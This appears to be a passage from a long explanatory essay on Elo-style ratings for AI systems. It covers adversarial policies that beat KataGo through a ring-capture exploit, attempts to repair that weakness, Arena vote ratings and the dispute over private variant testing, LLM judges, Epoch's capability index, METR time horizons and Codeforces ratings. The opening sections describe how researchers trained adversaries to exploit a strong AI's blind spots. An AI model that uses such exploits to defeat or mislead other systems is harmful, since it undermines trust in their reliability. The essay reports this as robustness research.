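In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) built such an opponent for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a neural network against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. When this adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could test KataGo on any position but couldn't see its weights.

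Their first adversary got KataGo to end games too early by passing when KataGo played without searching ahead. A simple rule against passing too early stopped it completely. The team then trained a new adversary that gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't drop until one move before the capture.

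| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Corresponding Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 623 points |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 263 points |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 164 points |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 search steps. At 10 million, a move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. Extra search helps against the adversary, but that much would be too slow for most uses.

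Yet human amateurs beat the adversary, even though the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. If rating gaps were additive, the adversary would be 623 points above KataGo, which is itself far above every human. In a real pool, the adversary's rating would depend mainly on its opponents. It would be at the top if it played only KataGo and fall towards the bottom if it played only people.

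People can use the exploit too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would almost never leave a human professional losing to anyone. Other players have since used the exploit against several strong Go programs. This reverses the roles in odds chess, since the person gives the large handicap and overcomes it by provoking the machine's mistakes.

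Wang and colleagues point out that the result challenges the spinning-top picture. In a pool containing only KataGo, an amateur and the adversary, Czarnecki's grouping method would put all three in the same group, although KataGo would normally be far above the amateur. The picture may still describe players who learn the game in ordinary ways, but it doesn't guarantee that a player near the top is safe from a specialist.

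### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions where the exploit was under way to start 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new version that used only 32 search steps per move. But after more training against the new version, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps, and 17.5% when it used 100,000.

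In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two others. One of the new repairs alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which analyses the board through small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The researchers trained new adversaries against each repaired program.

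| Repair | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Special training positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Special training positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a different trick, which gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The other three adversaries used variations of the ring attack. People find these variations about equally easy to deal with, but a version of KataGo that had learned to stop one could still lose to another.

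The repairs made attacks harder. After the program had gone through nine rounds of training, one newly trained adversary won 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took fairly little computing power. But an attacker could keep training after the defence was finished, often with much less computing power than the program's own training had used. The vision transformer result suggests that the convolutional design didn't cause the weakness. The researchers suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that trains only against itself may never face opponents that expose its weaknesses.

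### Average strength and worst-case strength

An ordinary Elo rating measures average strength, meaning how well a player does against the opponents in a pool. Worst-case strength is how well the player does against whichever opponent is best at beating it. Game theorists measure the shortfall as exploitability. In a game where two perfect players would each score 50%, a player's exploitability is

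highest score any opponent can achieve against it − 50%

The adversary's 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 search steps is at least 47.3 percentage points, out of a possible 50. It could be higher, because a better adversary might exist. Nobody can calculate the exact figure for Go, which has around 10^172 possible positions. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence about worst-case strength unless the attackers tried hard and in many different ways.

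KataGo's results against people who don't know the exploit are still a good guide to its next game against such a person. They become unreliable as a guide when opponents can study a copy of the program, practise against it as often as they like, and then play the same version. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that kept learning while attackers searched for weaknesses might be harder to exploit.

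Regan's limit on chess ratings assumes that a top engine could score at least 25% against any opponent, so it depends on the engine's worst-case strength. In Go, KataGo's average results at 4,096 search steps would have made a similar assumption look safe, but KataGo scored 2.7% against an adversary that amateurs can beat.

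## Rating language models by votes and by tasks

Unlike chess and Go, most of the work people give to language models has no rules that decide who won, so researchers have applied Elo's mathematics to these models in two other ways. In the first, people vote for the better of two models' answers, and each vote counts as a game. In the second, each task a model attempts counts as an opponent.

### How votes become ratings

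The best-known voting site is Arena, which began at UC Berkeley as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. As Willison (2025) describes, a visitor submits a prompt, two randomly selected models answer it anonymously, and the visitor picks the answer they like better. The operators fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and present the results on an Elo-style scale.

A gap of 400 points on this scale means voters should prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 91% of the time. This forecast applies to Arena's voters and the prompts they choose to write. It doesn't mean the higher-rated model is right 91% of the time, since voters may not know which answer is right.

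Easy prompts also keep the gaps small, much as draws do in chess. Suppose two models answer 80% of prompts equally well, so the votes on those split evenly, and the better model wins every vote on the other 20%. The better model then scores 60% overall, a gap of only 70 points.

On 22 November 2026, the Arena (2026) text leaderboard covered 427 models and drew on 9,241,799 votes. The table converts some of the ratings into the share of votes the leader should win.

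| Model | Rating | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (1st) | 1,527 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (5th) | 1,507 | 53% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) | 1,493 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 78% |

The top fifteen places span 34 points, so voters would prefer the fifteenth model to the first in about 45% of comparisons. Some of these places belong to the same model on different settings. Claude Opus 4.6 has 1,503 points on its high-effort setting and 1,496 without it, a difference as large as the gap between first and second place.

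The leader's advantage also depends on the prompts. On Arena's leaderboard for software and IT prompts, Gemini 4 Carbon leads by one point instead of seven. Arena's pool contains no human contestants, so its ratings can't measure how far any model is ahead of people. Researchers have still used the ratings as a general measure of capability when modelling how weaker AI systems might oversee stronger ones.

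### Private tests, presentation and a few odd votes

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that a few developers had privately tested several variants of a model on Arena before release and could withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

Testing many variants can raise a score by luck alone. If a variant gets 3,000 votes and wins about half of them, its rating has a standard error of 174 / √(3,000 × 0.25), or 6.4 points. Among 50 equally good variants, the highest-rated one will be overrated by about 2.25 standard errors on average, or 14 points. Ties between answers would reduce this error somewhat.

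The operators' own estimate is similar. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It rejects the critics' suggestion of a boost of more than 100 points, which came from a simulation where the critics chose the amount of random variation themselves. Luck alone would add 100 points to the best of 50 equal variants only if each variant had about 60 votes.

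An 11-point advantage raises a model's expected share of votes from 50% to only 51.6%, but it would have moved Claude Opus 5.5 from fifth place to third in November 2026. The operators' estimate therefore supports their own position on the size of the gaps but their critics' position on the ranking.

The calculation assumes that all the variants are equally good. If they differ, choosing the best one also produces a real improvement, and LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. However, the variant that voters prefer may not be the best for other purposes.

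The two sides also disagreed about other evidence:

| Criticism | Operators' reply |
|---|---|
| Submitting the same model twice can give substantially different scores | The scores in the example, 1,069 and 1,054, had overlapping margins of error of about 20 to 27 points |
| Using Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as judge |
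| Open models make up 8.8% of the leaderboard | The share was 40.9%, because the critics had left out models such as Llama and Gemma |
| Large developers get preferential treatment in private testing | Any developer may submit as many variants as Arena has room for |

Arena's operators promised to state the testing rules more clearly and to mark retired models. They will also label a released model's score provisional until it has 2,000 new votes if its developer tests more than ten variants at once. They confirmed that Arena shows the best models more often, to give visitors better answers. This choice of pairings can change the rating gaps when results aren't additive.

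Voters may also reward presentation. One way to correct for this is to add a style term to the Bradley–Terry gap:

gap = rating of A − rating of B + s × (style of A − style of B)

Here "style" could be the length of an answer or the amount of formatting, and s is the number of points one unit of it is worth. Suppose A wins 60% of votes against B, which is a gap of 70 points, and A's answers are twice as long as B's. If the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 55% of votes, the extra length is worth 35 points, or half of A's lead. Whether to subtract those points depends on the purpose of the rating, because some users want longer answers.

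In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used the September 2024 version of Arena's style-controlled leaderboard as their standard for human preferences.

A few votes can change which model ranks first. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), removing two votes from an older Arena dataset, or 0.003% of the total, moved GPT-4-0125-preview into first place ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, a user had preferred a much weaker model, Vicuna-13b or StripedHyena-Nous-7B, to GPT-4-0125-preview.

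Such upsets have a large effect on a Bradley–Terry fit, as they do on Elo updates. The two GPT-4 versions had almost equal ratings before the votes were removed, so removing them changed the versions' order but hardly changed the gap. The two were still adjacent on Arena's list in November 2026, at 283rd and 284th.

### When a language model is the judge

Human votes are expensive to collect, so researchers often have a language model choose between two answers. Xu and colleagues tested whether such judges' preferences are transitive. They took three models' answers to the same prompt and had the judge compare each pair in both orders, since judges tend to favour an answer because of its position. They counted the prompts where the judge preferred answer A to B, B to C and C to A.

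With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles occurred on 4% to 8.5% of prompts, depending on the three models being compared. They were most common when all three were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, cycles occurred on 21% to 23% of prompts. This is only slightly better than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each comparison, since two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't tell which answers were better and mostly followed its biases.

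These cycles largely disappeared when the researchers averaged over all prompts. Among 20 models, they found no cycles when GPT-4-Turbo made each comparison in both orders, and a few when it used a single random order for each comparison.

Averaging didn't make the gaps additive, though. Many automatic tests rank models by their win rates against one fixed opponent, and Xu and colleagues got different rankings when they changed that opponent, for example from Llama-3-70B to Claude-3-Opus. When they instead compared every pair of models and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings, the rank correlation with Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4% (Spearman) and from 82.1% to 86.3% (Kendall).

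Comparing every pair of models takes many matches, so they also designed a tournament that pairs a new model with opponents near its current rating. The number of opponents the new model needs is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of models. On a list as long as Arena's, that would be nine opponents instead of more than 400.

### Replacing the opponent with a task

A rating based on votes depends on the voters' taste. Where a task has a checkable answer, researchers can leave out the voters and treat the task as the opponent. The Elo formula then becomes

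P(success) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(ability − difficulty)/400))

A language model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. This formula is the simplest item response model. Such models come from educational testing, where they let examiners compare students who took different exams.

The gap between two models still gives the odds that one beats the other head-to-head. Suppose A solves 80% of tasks at some difficulty and B solves 50%, and their successes are independent. Only A succeeds in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of cases, and only B succeeds in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. If we ignore the cases where both succeed or both fail, A wins at odds of 4 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of 241 points. Under this formula, the odds would be the same on easier or harder tasks.

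Many tests also have a guessing floor, the success rate that a player with no skill reaches by chance. With four options per question, the floor is 25%. If we call the floor c, the formula becomes

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + 10^(−(ability − difficulty)/400))

A model 400 points below a four-option question should get it right 25% + 75% × 0.091 = 32% of the time, where the 25% is the chance of guessing correctly. If the rating formula ignored guessing, a 32% success rate would put the model only 132 points below the question. A model that knew nothing would still get 25% right by guessing, so it would seem to be only 191 points below the question, however hard the question was.

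Unlike the adversary that beat KataGo, fixed tasks don't adapt to exploit a model's weaknesses. A rating based on them therefore measures the model's average strength on those tasks, and is little evidence of how the model would do against someone trying to make it fail.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses an item response model to combine the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

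expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch uses the benchmark results to jointly estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 as anchors, so only differences between models are meaningful, as with Elo ratings.

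An ECI gap cannot be converted into a single win probability because benchmarks have different slopes. Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The table adds expected scores for a model with an ECI of 166. It also converts one ECI point into Elo-equivalent points, the Elo gap that would change the odds by the same factor.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
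|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Expected score at ECI 166 | 84% | 99% |
| One ECI point in Elo-equivalent points | 14 | 36 |

A ten-point ECI lead therefore corresponds to about 140 Elo-equivalent points on WeirdML and 365 on ARC-AGI. Both figures describe average scores on a whole benchmark, not the chance of solving a particular task.

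Pleasing voters and solving benchmark tasks are evidently different skills. In Epoch AI's *Models*, the highest ECI is 166, for an OpenAI model released on 3 September 2026. The next two models have 164 and 163, and the tenth has 158. OpenAI made six of these ten models but none of the top fifteen on Arena in November. The lists date from different months, and newer models explain some of the difference. But Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was seventh on Arena and must be below the ECI top ten, which includes no Anthropic model from that month.

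According to Epoch AI, a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI scale. *General capability*, an essay arguing that AI capability has no good scale, objects that the size of these steps comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. The objection is sound, because somebody could stretch the upper half of the scale, adjust the benchmark curves to match and fit the same scores equally well. The essay accepts that Elo has real units, because its gaps correspond to chances of winning, but says that these units don't carry over to anything other than beating opponents.

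A model's ECI also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch acknowledges that a specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field, and that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch leaves out benchmarks with Elo-style scores because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks that the model is expected to complete with a 50% success rate. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes. They estimated that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

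METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Each AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(human time)

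Here p is the model's chance of success, and b is how much the log-odds of success fall when a task takes people twice as long. This is an item response model in which the difficulty is the logarithm of human time. METR fits a and b separately for each model.

A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR says that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time therefore leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model.

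The measurements become very uncertain when a model can do most of the tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes a METR researcher's warning that the measurement is "extremely noisy". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

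### What doubling the length of a task costs

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The two figures show how quickly the model's success rate fell as tasks got longer.

At 27 minutes, the odds of success are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. At 289 minutes, they are even. The odds therefore fall by a factor of four, which corresponds to

400 × log10(4) = 241 Elo-equivalent points

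The longer task takes people 289/27 = 10.7 times as long as the shorter one, which is log2(10.7) = 3.42 doublings. Each doubling means a loss of 241/3.42, or about 70 points.

A model with the same slope as Claude Opus 4.5 and twice the horizon would be rated 70 points higher. Of the tasks that exactly one of the two models solved, the model with the longer horizon would have solved about 60%. If every model had this slope, doubling the horizon every seven months would add about 120 points a year, and doubling it every four months would add about 210.

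These conversions depend on several assumptions, the most basic being that the logistic curve has the right shape. Extending it to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which seems implausible for a model that solves half of all tasks lasting nearly five hours. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be much more sensitive to broken tasks.

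Every doubling of human time also has to add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with 228 tasks and 26 AI models by fitting a flexible curve. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but increased fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The range between Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons is almost entirely above the flat region, so 70 points per doubling may be reasonable there. It would be too high for most of the range from 2 to 30 minutes.

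The horizons also have to be accurate. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the 80% horizon stayed at 27 minutes, a doubling could correspond to anywhere from 44 to 120 points. The two horizons would probably move together, so this range is only a rough guide. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) raised its estimate of the 50% horizon by 11% after changing the tasks and the testing software.

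Finally, a single rating gap can describe the difference between two models only if their curves have the same slope. The curves for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 have different slopes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon but a longer 80% horizon, 32 minutes compared with 27. Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore better on long tasks and slightly worse on short ones.

### Can one scale hold people and models?

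METR measures the length of a task by how long people take to complete it, but doesn't rate the people as players. Because the length is based only on people who succeeded, a model with a five-hour horizon doesn't necessarily perform as well as a person given five hours. That person might succeed 90% of the time, or 40%. To rate people, METR would need their success rates under a fixed time limit.

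Even with those success rates, one number might not be enough. Suppose a person and a model take two tests:

| | Visual puzzles | Specialist science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 95% | 30% |
| Model | 40% | 85% |

The person and the language model have the same total score, so a simple item response model gives them the same ability. It predicts that each will score 67.5% on the puzzles and 57.5% on the science questions, and each of these four predictions is off by 27.5 percentage points. The person is 582 Elo points ahead on the puzzles, and the language model is 448 points ahead on the science questions. Adding puzzles would put the person ahead overall, while adding science questions would put the language model ahead.

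Real models have similarly uneven skills. METR expects their horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of economically valuable work. At 70 points per doubling, each tenfold difference in horizon corresponds to about 234 Elo-equivalent points.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's latest evidence on skills relevant to AI research. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same models kept improving quickly on tasks that a computer can check, so a scale built from those tasks would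 overstate their ability at work that needs judgement.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of real research tasks that AI systems completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This makes METR's time horizons a poor basis for rating a model against a human researcher at work. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because real tasks and benchmark tasks differ in how people choose them and judge success.

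Elo gaps are also unreliable on tests that people or models have nearly mastered. If a person answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and a model answers 99, the formula gives a gap of 122 points, which one mistake in the answer key could create or remove. A perfect score would imply an infinite rating, so Epoch AI treats it as 99.9%. If the slope were fixed by the Elo formula, this would put a model 1,200 points above the benchmark, a figure that comes from the rounding rule rather than from any observed failures.

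Harder tests would help, but there are few human results for them. METR's 2026 task collection had 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the human sample as small and biased, and many of the tasks as unrealistic. METR's own description partly supports this. Most of its testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they work without the background knowledge an employee would have about a familiar project.

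METR's data are better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how far they are from people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data and finds that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. But if the measured human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 85 Elo-equivalent points at 70 points per doubling. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that people sometimes fail.

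## Contests with many players, teams or shared interests

Every contest discussed so far has had two sides, whether the opponent was a player, another model's answer or a task. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) describes Elo as a system for symmetric two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. But a programming contest can have thousands of entrants, football teams have members who help or hinder each other, and a negotiation may leave everyone better off.

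### Turning a finishing order into ratings

The simplest way to rate a contest with many entrants is to treat each pair of entrants as a separate game, won by whoever finished higher. A contest with seven players then produces 21 results. The average contest on Codeforces, a large programming-contest website, has 2,999 entrants (Ebtekar and Liu, 2021, *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*), so it produces about 4.5 million results.

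These results aren't independent. A programmer who misreads a problem may fall behind 500 people because of that one mistake. A rating system can allow for this by assuming that each entrant has a single level of performance per contest, somewhat above or below their usual skill, and treating the finishing order as the order of these performances.

The Plackett–Luce model does this with the same strengths as Bradley–Terry. It fills the places from the top, and each remaining player's chance of taking the next place is their share of the remaining strength. If A, B and C have strengths a, b and c, then

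P(A first, B second, C third) = a / (a + b + c) × b / (b + c)

If players A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, and each player's chance of taking the next place is proportional to their strength among those left, A comes first half the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth. The probability that they finish in the order A, B, C is 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. The odds that A finishes ahead of B are 3 to 2, no matter who else takes part.

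A rating gap therefore still gives the chance of finishing ahead of a given rival, but not the chance of winning the contest. A player rated 400 points above each of 100 equal rivals has a 91% chance of finishing ahead of a given rival, but only a 10/(10 + 100), or 9%, chance of winning.

To rate a newcomer from a single contest, researchers look for the rating that best explains the newcomer's rank. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, describe how this works for Codeforces. For a player rated r, add up each opponent's chance of finishing ahead:

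expected number ahead = sum over opponents i of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400))

Suppose a language model comes second in a contest with three people rated 1,400, 1,600 and 1,800, so one person finishes ahead of it. If the model's rating were 1,600, the formula would give an expected 1.5 people ahead of it. That expected number falls to 1 at a rating of about 1,746, which becomes the model's rating for that contest.

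Ebtekar and Liu's system, Elo-MMR, similarly estimates an entrant's performance from their rank, then averages it with their earlier performances, giving less weight to extreme results. On Codeforces data, its predictions of which of two entrants would do better were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.3% for Codeforces's own system.

Elo-MMR is only slightly more accurate, but it is harder to manipulate. TopCoder, an older contest site, gives larger rating changes to people with erratic results. A player there could do badly on purpose for a while, then do their best and gain more points than they had lost. Players of the video game Pokémon Go exploited the same flaw in Glicko-2. Ebtekar and Liu prove that under Elo-MMR a higher rank never lowers a player's rating, so nobody gains by losing deliberately.

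### AI systems among human programmers

Codeforces ratings are an attractive way to compare AI systems with people because the human ratings come from real contests among one large pool of competitors. According to *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026), a rating of 1,600 puts someone in the top 11% of active participants, and 2,400 in the top 1%.

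Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports a Codeforces rating of 3,455 for the system. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering* lists 2,512 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 2,352 for Claude Opus 4.6. Deep Think's 1,103-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to an expected score of 99.8%. But these ratings are estimates. Google's *gemini 3 deep think model evaluation* describes a test on 222 problems of at least medium difficulty, from contests held between April and October 2025.

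Researchers estimate such ratings in several ways. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) uses an item response model with the difficulty that Codeforces gives each problem after the contest. This method considers only whether a solution passes and ignores speed. *Solvita* (2026) comes closer to a real contest because its system submits answers during the official contest window and takes a place in the human standings, but it still presents the result as an estimate, not an official rating.

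The number of attempts also affects a model's rating. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) allows up to eight submissions per problem and adjusts the score for the penalties a contestant would expect. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time in one attempt will solve it 57% of the time in eight, if the attempts are independent. Without a penalty, that improvement is worth about 430 rating points. Human contestants may also resubmit, but they can't write eight complete solutions in parallel.

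Zheng and colleagues measured how much such choices matter, using five language models and two contests from each of Codeforces' four divisions:

| What changed | Largest difference for one model |
|---|---|
| Correct solution submitted first or after all the failures | 394 points |
| Division of the contests | 1,122 points |
| Average over the same contests in a repeated run | 349 points |

Some of the 1,122 points must be luck, because there were only two contests per division. The researchers also wrote their own test cases with the help of language models, because Codeforces keeps its official tests private. But other work shows similar swings. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that one model performed above 2,600 in one contest and below 1,000 in another, where it solved no problems. DeepSeek-R1's published rating fell from 2,029 to 1,530 between two reports on the same version. Averaging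 over dozens of contests reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove differences in the rules.

Live contests give more convincing evidence that AI systems have overtaken the best human programmers. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, an OpenAI system scored 8,300 points and the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The system had no internet access but could use extra computation during the contest. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) adds that the system solved five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

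*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The top human scored 498.27. The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students, though not necessarily on computation, which can make a large difference. On the 2025 problems, a smaller model went from 291 points to 468 when it could repeatedly generate, test and refine its solutions.

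Neither victory gives a rating gap, because no finite rating fits a system that nobody beats. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the rating at which the expected number of opponents finishing ahead equals the system's rank, which is 1 for the winner. A system that beats 12 equally strong opponents is therefore rated 417 points above them, whatever its winning margin.

A single win can also exaggerate a system's usual strength. In December 2025, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI beat 804 people in a four-hour AtCoder contest, using about $1,300 worth of calls to other companies' models. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) reports that the agent had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests and its overall rating would put it only 66th among active users. Ratings in this series don't fall after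 a bad result, so they probably favour people who have entered many contests.

### Adding players together into teams

Microsoft developed TrueSkill, a rating system for teams and individuals, for the video game Halo. It describes each player's skill with a mean, which is the best estimate, and a standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty. In the model, a player's performance in a match is their skill plus random variation, and a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. The team with the higher total wins.

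Suppose a veteran and a newcomer play against two regulars, and everyone's performance varies by 4 points from match to match:

| Player | Mean and uncertainty before | After the regulars win |
|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 30 ± 2 | 29.7 ± 2.0 |
| Newcomer | 24 ± 6 | 20.9 ± 5.3 |
| First regular | 27 ± 2 | 27.3 ± 2.0 |
| Second regular | 25 ± 2 | 25.3 ± 2.0 |

The veteran and the newcomer total 54, and the regulars total 52. The uncertainty in this 2-point lead is the square root of the sum of the squares of the separate uncertainties. Variation in performance contributes 4 × 4² = 64 to the sum, and uncertainty about the players' skills contributes 2² + 6² + 2² + 2² = 48. The sum is 112, and its square root is 10.6. The lead is therefore 2/10.6 = 0.19 standard deviations, which gives the veteran and the newcomer a 57% chance of winning on the normal curve.

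When a newcomer and a veteran lose as a team, TrueSkill lowers each player's mean in proportion to the square of their uncertainty. If the newcomer's uncertainty is three times the veteran's, the newcomer loses nine times as many points. The newcomer's uncertainty also shrinks more. The calculation is harder with draws or more than two teams, so TrueSkill passes approximate estimates back and forth between players and teams until the estimates settle.

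TrueSkill is less accurate when thousands of people compete individually. Ebtekar and Liu tested it on Codeforces data, where it predicted only 61.7% of pairs correctly. They suspect that its approximate calculation becomes inaccurate when there are many distinct places, since it was about as accurate as Elo-MMR when there were fewer than about 60 places.

Adding teammates' skills together also gives the zero of the scale a meaning it lacks in Elo. If every player's mean rises by 10 points, a match between two teams of two is unaffected, but a team of three gains 10 points on a team of two. The zero matters when sides differ in size, as in the party game Mafia, where one deceiver may face several villagers.

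A more basic problem is that partners can complement or hinder each other. A league of two-person football teams might have equal numbers of strikers and goalkeepers, all equally good at their jobs, where a striker and a goalkeeper beat two strikers or two goalkeepers in 76% of matches. If everybody plays in every kind of team equally often, they all get the same rating, so adding partners' ratings gives each team a 50% chance of winning every match. A rating system could add a bonus for each pair of partners, but a league of 100 players has 4,950 possible pairs, and most of them may never play together.

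### When rivals can choose whom to attack

With three or more rivals, skill can become a disadvantage. In a game based on an old puzzle about a three-way duel, three players take turns throwing a ball at one another, in an order they draw by lot. Anyone who gets hit is out, and the last player left wins. A always hits, B hits 80% of the time and C hits 50%.

In two-player games, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time and A beats C 75% of the time. These are odds of 1.5, 2 and 3 to 1, which put A 70 points ahead of B and B 120 points ahead of C. Since 1.5 × 2 = 3, the gaps add up and Elo fits all three results exactly.

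When all three play, A and B throw at each other, because each is the other's most dangerous rival. C does best by missing on purpose until A or B is out, and then gets the first throw at the survivor. The table compares the Plackett–Luce forecast from the two-player ratings with each player's actual chance of winning.

| Player | Plackett–Luce forecast | Actual chance | Chance if A and B first unite against C |
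|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 43% |
| B | 33% | 18% | 55% |
| C | 17% | 52% | 2% |

C, the worst thrower, wins more than half the games. If A and B agree to eliminate C before they fight each other, and both keep their word, each does better and C almost never wins, even though nobody's skill has changed. In other games, a player who can no longer win may still decide which rival does, and a grudge can then affect the result more than a 70-point rating gap.

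Poker players usually measure success by winnings per hand, because a good player gives up most hands early for a small loss. Someone who wins 15 hands out of 100 may make money while someone who wins 30 loses it. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported that their program Pluribus had played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. The standard error was 25 thousandths, so Pluribus was probably better than its opponents, but the size of its advantage was very uncertain. The figure also depends on the opponents, since weaker ones would lose money faster.

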